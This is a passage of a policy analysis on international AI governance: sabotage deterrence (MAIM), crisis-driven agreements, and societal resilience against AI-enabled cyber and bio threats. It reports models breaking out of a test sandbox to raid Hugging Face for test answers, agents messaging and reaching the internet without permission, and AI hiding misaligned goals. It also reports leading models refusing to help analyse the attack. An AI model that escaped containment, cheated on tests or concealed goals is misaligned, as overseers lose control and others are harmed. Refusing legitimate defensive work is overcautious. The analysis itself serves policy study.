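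The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a country from pursuing its project. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it, so it might as well try. As an invented example, suppose a project costs 1 and winning is worth 20. If sabotage works 80% of the time, going ahead is still worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 on average. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time before the project stopped being worthwhile. At 80%, the threatening state would have to add a punishment worth nearly 4, such as an attack on something other than AI. MIRI expects MAIM to drift towards such punishments, which are more likely to end in war.

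Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. Protecting a project takes money and time that would otherwise go into research, and the rival might choose less alarming methods to avoid attack. If it ignored every warning, other countries would at least know what it intended.

The threat also weakens with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and want it to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until countries can set up arrangements they can verify.

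To maintain the threat, countries would have to leave their AI projects exposed on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the best advice for a country that wants to keep its lead is to guard its weights and methods. A lab that a foreign state can easily disrupt may also be easy for criminals to rob. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted the theft of weights as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between countries.

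RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead make the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give rivals less reason to attempt one. Mazarr, also at RAND, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. But resilience alone would not slow a race, and a rival that fears an AI project will fear it more once the project can't be stopped.

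### Between a bluff and a war

A threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres may be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance, which is uncertain, is a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that as labs improve their security, quiet sabotage may stop working, leaving only missile strikes. A government could then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. MAIM also works only if all the relevant actors already believe in it, and in a crisis some of them may not know the rules. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that uncertainty about the threshold pushes rivals to strike early, because waiting might leave it too late to act.

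MAIM's defenders propose starting with small, deniable acts of sabotage and escalating only if the rival carries on, so that each act serves as a warning. But if the victim can't tell sabotage from an accident, or one enemy from another, it won't know whose demand to meet. So the most deniable acts, though the safest, are the least informative as warnings.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the steps, assuming the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

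| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its inventors describe. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and the Qiushi essay in November may be a reason to raise the first. But raising it would increase the chance of a confrontation in the same proportion as the chance of success.

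Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead a frightened country to attack whether or not anyone had a theory of deterrence. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but for Hendrycks and Khoja the real coercion is a bid for total dominance. Their defence has some merit, since even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sceptical of MAIM, can't say whether it or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Still, either is much more dangerous than an agreement that both sides keep.

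### Destroying compute when a deal fails

Plan A uses a threat of destruction to protect an existing agreement. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, so that both returned roughly to where they started instead of racing with the extra compute. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described two ways to arrange this. New chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Or each country could build its new data centres within the other's reach, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either country could then send troops to seize the other's data centres rather than fire missiles at a site near Washington or Beijing. He wants carrying out the threat to be very expensive, so that nobody would do it over a tariff.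 The host countries would have to agree, and he admits that hosting the data centres would give them real power over the outcome.

Tom Davidson considers whether threats of retaliation could replace an agreement in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A's projections, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The plan's developers estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors would have to notice a breach, and a government act on it, within that time.

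Davidson worries most that a government wouldn't carry out its threat. A country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation protects the country that cheated, whereas in nuclear deterrence it restrains the aggressor. The attack would also have to destroy far more than data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, this could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

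China would have another reason to hesitate before retaliating. Plan A projects that in 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. After mutual destruction, both would fall back on older chips kept in storage, of which China would have 8% and the United States 80%. Punishing an American breach would therefore leave China to continue the race with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

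Kokotajlo agrees that governments might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". He imagines a new American president who trusts a lab's claim to have solved alignment, while other countries are unsure. He thinks those countries would act if they were terrified, but would probably let the Americans go ahead and hope if they only had doubts. He argues that the world would still be better off for having had several slower years to prepare. That is a fair defence of Plan A as a whole, but it still leaves the threat of retaliation weakest when experts disagree about the danger, as they usually do.

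One of Davidson's suggested fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. It would also contradict the principle that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, which Bessent says Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

### More countries with a switch

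Destroying compute gets more complicated when a third power can build frontier AI. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go. If they were within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could plan a breakout together.

Under a more ambitious design from 2026, an international organisation would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Every member state could monitor the work and halt it, starting with shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, acting alone. The organisation could cut off a rogue member's access, and the members could stop the organisation if it tried to seize power. Countries such as France and Britain could start the coalition, leave it open to others, and announce what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene.

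Sharing the power to stop AI makes it harder for one or two governments to use that power for themselves, but it creates more opportunities for misuse. If each member had a 1% chance per year of halting everything by mistake or to extort a concession, two members would produce a wrongful halt in about 2% of years and 20 members in about 18%. The members could require a majority vote, but then a member that cheated could block action against itself if it had enough allies.

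Middle powers depend on the United States for chips and often for defence, so the US government might not believe a European threat against an American lab. The design also requires the leading countries to put their most valuable machines under shared control, a larger concession than the inspections they already refuse.

### What threats can add to an agreement

Compute destruction and the shared design both need chip records, inspections and agreed rules before anyone can make a threat, so neither can replace an agreement. MAIM can begin without one, since spies and military hackers already watch foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it. But without inspections, states would have to guess what their rivals were building, and a wrong guess could start a war, so MAIM is more likely to add a danger than to remove one if it takes the place of an agreement.

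Threats are more promising as support for an agreement than as a replacement for one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that the tools of deterrence could develop into tools for a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate a similar hope with invented payoffs, in which a country gets 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and nothing if only the other races. If joint restraint is also worth 3, holding back makes sense only if the country is certain that the other will too. They suppose that cooperation and deterrence together make joint restraint safer and raise its value to 5. A one-in-three chance that the other will hold back is then enough. But they warn that threats could create enough hostility to make cooperation impossible.

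An agreement would also let governments begin with milder penalties. Once inspectors had confirmed a breach, the other members could resume research or cut off the violator's chip supply, and keep sabotage as a last resort. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, because verification would make a slowdown easier to enforce and a mistaken attack less likely.

Governments that reject MAIM still need to discuss sabotage, because their rivals may be preparing it. They could start by telling each other which acts against a data centre they would treat as an attack. The United States and China now have a channel for AI incidents, but neither has defined an incident, so it is unclear whether sabotage counts as one.

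## Could a crisis bring governments back to the table?

Leicht and the Chatham House analysts doubt that governments will accept serious limits on AI in advance, but expect them to be more willing once AI has done visible harm. Leicht calls this "a posteriori" governance, meaning agreements that respond to an event instead of anticipating it. His possible triggers include a costly arms race, AI-assisted pathogens or cyberattacks that threaten whole states, and the spread of dangerous AI to rogue groups. He expects many small openings for such agreements rather than one large one. Wilkinson and colleagues add accidents, such as a failure at several large AI providers that takes down banks and hospitals at the same time.

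### How a crisis changes politics

In normal times, a ministry, a company or a few legislators can block an agreement that most voters have never heard of. A crisis attracts public attention and makes inaction look dangerous. Power shifts for a while to a few leaders and technical officials, and anyone who obstructs them risks being blamed for the next disaster. When attention fades, the opponents regroup and the chance for an agreement passes.

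The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials admitted it only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. By September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents. They could move that fast because the agency already existed and had the staff to draft the convention.

Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. Framing matters because governments cooperate only if they see the event as a shared danger rather than one company's mistake. Someone needs the authority to act, and others have to accept it as legitimate. Decisions need existing channels, such as laws, emergency procedures and international bodies, because a crisis rarely creates these from nothing. Finally, the main players need incentives to keep the new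 rules after the fear has passed.

### Three earlier crises

| Crisis | What lasted | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board, the Basel III rules on bank capital, and a larger role for the G20 | All major economies suffered at once, and central banks already had emergency powers |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | A more centralised British response to cyberattacks, but little international change | Experts cooperated informally, but no international body had jurisdiction |
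| COVID-19, 2019–22 | A Pandemic Agreement with weak commitments | Governments disputed the origin of the virus, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines |

The financial crisis is the best case for the thesis. It destroyed more than $2 trillion of asset value, and regulators understood how trouble at one bank spread to the next. They also made some reforms automatic. Regulators now score the largest banks, and any bank above a threshold gets closer supervision and has to hold more capital, without a new political argument each time. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

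WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. An independent researcher stopped it by buying a web domain, and Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack. United Nations experts had already worked out norms for what states may not do in cyberspace by 2015, so Wilkinson and colleagues seem generous in crediting the attack with clarifying them.

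COVID-19 shows that even an enormous disaster can produce little cooperation. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization could advise governments but couldn't force them to act.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose these cases for their variety and explained the results afterwards, so the cases can't show how often crises lead to good rules. Only the financial crisis produced strong international rules. An AI disaster could easily look more like COVID-19, since it might start in one country, have a disputed cause, and give other governments an obvious company or state to blame.

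### Terms made in haste

Leicht expects presidents to settle AI agreements in late-night sessions, with whatever advisers they can gather. He compares this to the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, when leaders ignored expert advice because the public wanted to punish Germany. He thinks the resulting poverty and resentment contributed to the collapse of German democracy. Historians disagree about how much the treaty was to blame, but leaders could make a similar mistake with AI. After an attack that used an open-weight model, for example, they might ban the publication of all such models overnight, including ones that defenders need.

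### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

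Hugging Face shut the OpenAI models out after two days and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and admits that in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that behavior was.

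More incidents emerged over the following weeks. Mission Local reports that AI systems from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to a case in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had disclosed the German case at the time, so other companies couldn't learn from it before July.

### What the alarms produced

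The Hugging Face incident led to new proposals in Congress. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy, according to a Reuters story on the website of Lieu's office. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy later introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

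Some of this activity had other causes. A House bill on reporting dangerous capabilities dates from 25 June, before the break-in, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September, prompted mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

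The executive branch moved more slowly at first. The voluntary testing framework that officials presented in early August contained no process for public incident reporting, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) points out. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy. This did no known damage, but the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that labs must disclose incidents immediately. Days later it put Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Michael is the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, so a lab on bad terms with the Pentagon may hesitate to tell him more than it must.

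### Did they lead to the US-China dialogue?

American and Chinese delegations had already discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, before the break-in. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its models' role, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a report that the two governments had already planned their September meeting.

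An earlier shock probably mattered more. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos as the first model to cause panic in Washington. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent was drawn into AI policy by banks' warnings that advanced models could expose the payment systems that banks depend on. Bessent, however, said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. In May the Carnegie Endowment also noted that Chinese researchers had begun running their own tests for extreme risks.

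The July incident may still have influenced what the two governments discussed. In May they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September, Bessent was proposing that each government warn the other about serious AI incidents. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't prove that the July incident led to the proposal.

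The alarm didn't make either side more willing to compromise. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that, in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, Bessent threatened sanctions over Chinese models that copied American ones, while Beijing considered limiting foreign access to its best models. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said in September that chip controls were not part of the talks.

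The most practical help across the Pacific came without any diplomacy. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) presents this as proof of the value of Chinese openness. Chen, Tao and Chen write for a state newspaper, but their account relies on Reuters.

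This record only partly fits the thesis. Mythos prompted talks before it had caused a disaster, so governments can respond to a frightening capability as well as to harm. But their agreements were modest, and the US executive order that followed was voluntary. In the July incident, one American company's models broke into another American company and did little damage, so it wasn't the kind of crisis Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind either. The year's near misses led mainly to talks, bills and voluntary guidance. We can learn much less from them about how governments would respond to a disaster.

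### What governments and labs can prepare

| Preparation | Who would do it | What it would help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty modules | Diplomats, with text from outside experts | Saves weeks of drafting | Leaders may ignore a text they didn't ask for |
| Agreed red lines | Governments, possibly through the UN | Settles in advance which events require a response | Governments may dispute whether someone crossed a line |
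| Emergency powers with set triggers | National legislatures | Gives officials clear authority and limits | Leaders may abuse the powers or keep them too long |
| Shutdown procedures | Labs and cloud companies | Stops a dangerous system within hours | They don't reach weights that people have downloaded |
| Expert back-channels | Testing institutes and cyber agencies | Lets specialists compare evidence before leaders accuse each other | China is outside the main network of institutes |
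| Incident reporting | Labs and regulators | Gives warning before serious harm | Labs may use narrow definitions to avoid reporting |

Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty drafts with a fixed core and optional parts that negotiators can adapt to the event. Their precedent is the cut in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, that governments added to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, when an American-led draft had been ready for years. But no sudden disaster prompted that agreement, so the example shows the value of having a text ready more than the value of a crisis. Leicht also wants measures that work separately, so that exhausted leaders can accept one without taking the whole package. He wants them written in the language of the officials who will apply them, such as those in security or labour.

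A law might let a government demand a lab's data or suspend a service for a few days after a defined event. Wilkinson and colleagues add that courts should supervise such powers. The June export order against Anthropic shows why such rules matter, because officials acted fast but had no agreed measure of how serious the danger was. Wilkinson and colleagues also distinguish circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, from kill switches, which stop the whole system.

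The testing institutes could form rapid-response teams, starting with allies that already share intelligence. Switzerland, Qatar and Singapore could offer neutral places to meet, though Leicht worries that such governments know too little about AI to be much help. Existing bodies could act without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover market shocks caused by AI.

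Governments also need trustworthy evidence about who or what caused an incident. After the July break-in, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, starting a month after the first signs, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Foreign governments would probably not accept such a restricted investigation of an attack on their own banks.

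### From first report to joint action

Suppose that agents from an American lab break into a payments company that serves banks in New York, Frankfurt and Shanghai. If everyone moves as fast as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, events unfold like this:

| Day | What happens | Where the delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents break in | The lab doesn't know they have left the test |
| 2 | The payments company shuts them out | It can't tell where they came from |
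| 5 | It announces the attack | Investigators in three countries hold different pieces of evidence |
| 9 | The lab recognises its own agents | Earlier signs hadn't reached the right people |
| 10 | The lab tells the company and the public | Officials have to decide who calls Beijing and what to disclose |
| 11 or later | The governments agree on joint action | They may first have to negotiate what to share |

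The joint action could be simple. The lab would stop the models and preserve its records, the payments company would give investigators in all three countries the same evidence, and the banks would replace any stolen passwords. Officials might arrange this on day 11 if they had a procedure prepared, but otherwise it could take weeks, since Washington and Beijing have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.

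Even an excellent treaty couldn't help before day 9, because until then nobody knows that an AI lab is involved. A lab legally required to report within 72 hours of recognising its agents could wait until day 12, and one with 15 days could wait until day 24. California has a 24-hour deadline, but only for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, 2025).

Reporting near misses would help most. OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but California's law didn't require the company to report either event. The law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet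 the threshold". A broader rule would produce many false alarms, and regulators would need enough technical staff to tell which reports mattered.

### Reasons not to rely on a crisis

People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it and can still change course. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a very capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Its developers would then see no warning, and the first visible failure could be permanent. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before governments could meet. Better crisis plans might reduce deaths from a pandemic, but they would not help against an AI that had already escaped all control.

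A crisis can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans into spending more on missiles and space, and an attack with Chinese AI might convince Washington that it needed stronger AI sooner. Brookings warns that in a military crisis, governments might retaliate with AI-enabled weapons that could also fail and make the conflict worse. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an event that changed international governance. Those attacks led to closer cooperation on security, but also to two long wars.

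Governments can also use crisis planning as an excuse for doing nothing else. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports channels for managing crises but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI. Such support makes crisis planning easier to adopt than a treaty, but the planning also lets a government claim to be dealing with the danger while development continues unchanged. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and would prefer governments to agree before anyone gets hurt.

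## How can harm be limited if no one slows AI development?

Resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm by AI systems already in use, is the one fallback that still works if no one slows AI development. A pause depends on rivals keeping to it, but a country can protect its hospitals, banks and power stations without their agreement. A hospital with up-to-date software, for example, is safer whatever anyone else does.

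Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers build them, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They instead consider how society can reduce the harm from a capability that many people already have, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage afterwards.

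### An attack on a hospital

Suppose criminals download Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom.

| Step | What it could involve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the attack | Developers leave hacking material out of training, and police arrest the gangs | Criminals can choose another model or live where nobody will prosecute them |
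| Defend against it | The hospital installs security fixes, keeps medical equipment on a separate network and watches for intruders | One forgotten machine may let the attackers in |
| Remedy the damage | Staff work on paper while they restore records from backups, and other hospitals take urgent patients | The attackers may have encrypted the backups too |

None of these steps has to be perfect. In an invented example, the first prevents half of all attempts, the second stops 90% of the rest, and the third prevents lasting harm in 80% of the attacks that get through. Only one attempt in 100 then does lasting harm. But if AI makes attempts a hundred times as common, the hospital suffers as much lasting harm as it would have without protection before the increase.

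Attacks are already cheap to attempt. When Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks in December 2026, each successful attack cost about $42. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks. On a small network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. However, nobody was defending these networks, and AISI cautioned that the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended one.

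### How long defenders have

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. That lag is typical for hacking, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the gap as advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed lab's protections.

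The notice is short compared with the time it takes to fix software. Flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. If users need three months, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix within one to four months of the closed model's release. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Kimi trailed by only 64 days when its weights came out, so the typical user would still be unprotected when the open model arrived.

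Once a fix is published, attackers can also see where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. Bogaart and colleagues point out that phones and routers also receive fixes some time after publication, and that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed against Chrome too. Defenders therefore need faster updates as well as an early start.

Other defences take longer.

| Defensive task | How long it takes |
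|---|---|
| Patching an exploited flaw | Typically three months |
| Developing and authorising the first COVID-19 vaccines | About 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome |
| Bringing in a rule on DNA orders that American officials had already written | 12 months |
| Replacing current encryption with methods that resist quantum computers | About 11 years, under an American proposal from 2024 |

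Only patching can be done in four to seven months. The figure for encryption matters because, as Martin reports, AI companies have disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption now in use. Anthropic responded by blocking all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. The block gives more time, but only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

Defenders at least know roughly what is coming, because closed models gain new abilities before open-weight models do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, where both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If only the closed labs slowed down, followers would catch up sooner and defenders would get less notice of each new ability. Governments that rely on this notice therefore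 have a reason to let the leading labs keep going, which is a problem for anyone who wants both stronger defences and slower development.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest known attempt to use the head start. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April. By Anthropic's count, these and later partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious or critical.

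In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for vetted security teams. At the lowest level, which covers work such as analysing malicious software, safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 still blocked 46 of 50 test tasks. At the next level, for teams authorised to attack systems to test them, the safeguards blocked none, and Claude completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as without safeguards. A small hospital is unlikely to have such a team, so it will benefit mostly through the companies that supply its software.

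Discoveries have far outnumbered fixes. By early November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, with 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the number of findings had grown by 11,813 in about eight weeks, while the number of fixes had grown by only 15. At that pace, the often unpaid maintainers of open-source projects would need nearly 50 years to clear the 4,866 confirmed flaws that Anthropic has already reported to them.

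The real pace is surely faster than the dashboard shows. VulnCheck, which sells security data, has counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the dashboard marks as fixed, and Anthropic updates the dashboard only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis of the same figures, that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to the dashboard.

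Even so, Anthropic agrees there is a bottleneck. It said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It now lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the work onto them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the effect on Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg received 45 reports and examined 34, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor.

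Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before anyone used them. The number alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some efforts focus on fixing software flaws. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). AI can both find flaws and write fixes, but research cited by The Hacker News shows that AI-written fixes can introduce new weaknesses, so somebody still has to check them.

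### Removing hacking lessons from an open model

Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw a model or monitor its users, but they can choose what it learns. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison showing the effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

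| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material lost only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the version without it still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's testing. The effect could be larger in an attack with several stages. If an attack needed five successes in a row, each as likely as in Moonshot's test, the removal would reduce the chance of completing it in one try from 61% to 35%. But an attacker can try again, or use DeepSeek's model instead.

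Hacking knowledge is probably hard to remove, because much of what a model needs to repair software is also useful for breaking it. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous overlaps less with what most customers want, so the same method might work better for biology, though Moonshot's result is not evidence of that.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus with an AI model's help would probably have to buy synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. This screening works whichever model the customer used, so it remains useful after a model's weights have spread.

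The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screen, starting a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, American law still didn't require every company to screen its orders, so anyone refused by one supplier could look for another.

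AI can also weaken the screening. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers worked with suppliers on a fix that caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work, but it protects only the companies that install it.

Nobody has measured the gap between open and closed models in biology as carefully as in hacking. If the gap in biology is similar, even a rule already written would take effect too late, unless officials started putting it in place before the closed labs' models reached the dangerous level.

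### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to "become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they think society needs more than well-behaved models and restrictions on who gets them. They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. If they are right, society has longer to prepare than you would guess from model scores.

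Kapoor and colleagues' position is harder to dismiss than ordinary scepticism because they regard AI as a transformative technology. But they are founding an organisation to research resilience, so they have an interest in it being seen as important. Glasswing supports their claim that resilience is neglected, since much effort has gone into finding flaws but little, at least in public, into fixing them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) gives another example, warning that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. An operator that can't run a power station without its AI tools is vulnerable even if no one attacks them.

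Slow adoption of AI by organisations gives society more time by delaying some harms, but it also delays defences. A bank may take years to adopt a new model, while a criminal gang can adopt it the day its weights become available.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after the open-weight GLM-5.3 appeared. His view faced an early test in the autumn of 2026, when a wave of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including PHP, on which much of the web runs. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert admits that "fine" may have been the wrong word but still expects an expensive period of turbulence rather than a collapse. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for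 instance, works only if a victim visits the attacker's page. He says he is nervous about his prediction, and a few weeks can't prove it right, but so far the software industry has been strained and has not collapsed.

### Threats that resilience can't absorb

Many people who expect superintelligence, including some of the industry's harshest critics, think it would overwhelm the slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues rely on. People who hold this view see little point in preparing hospitals and banks for a system that could defeat every preparation.

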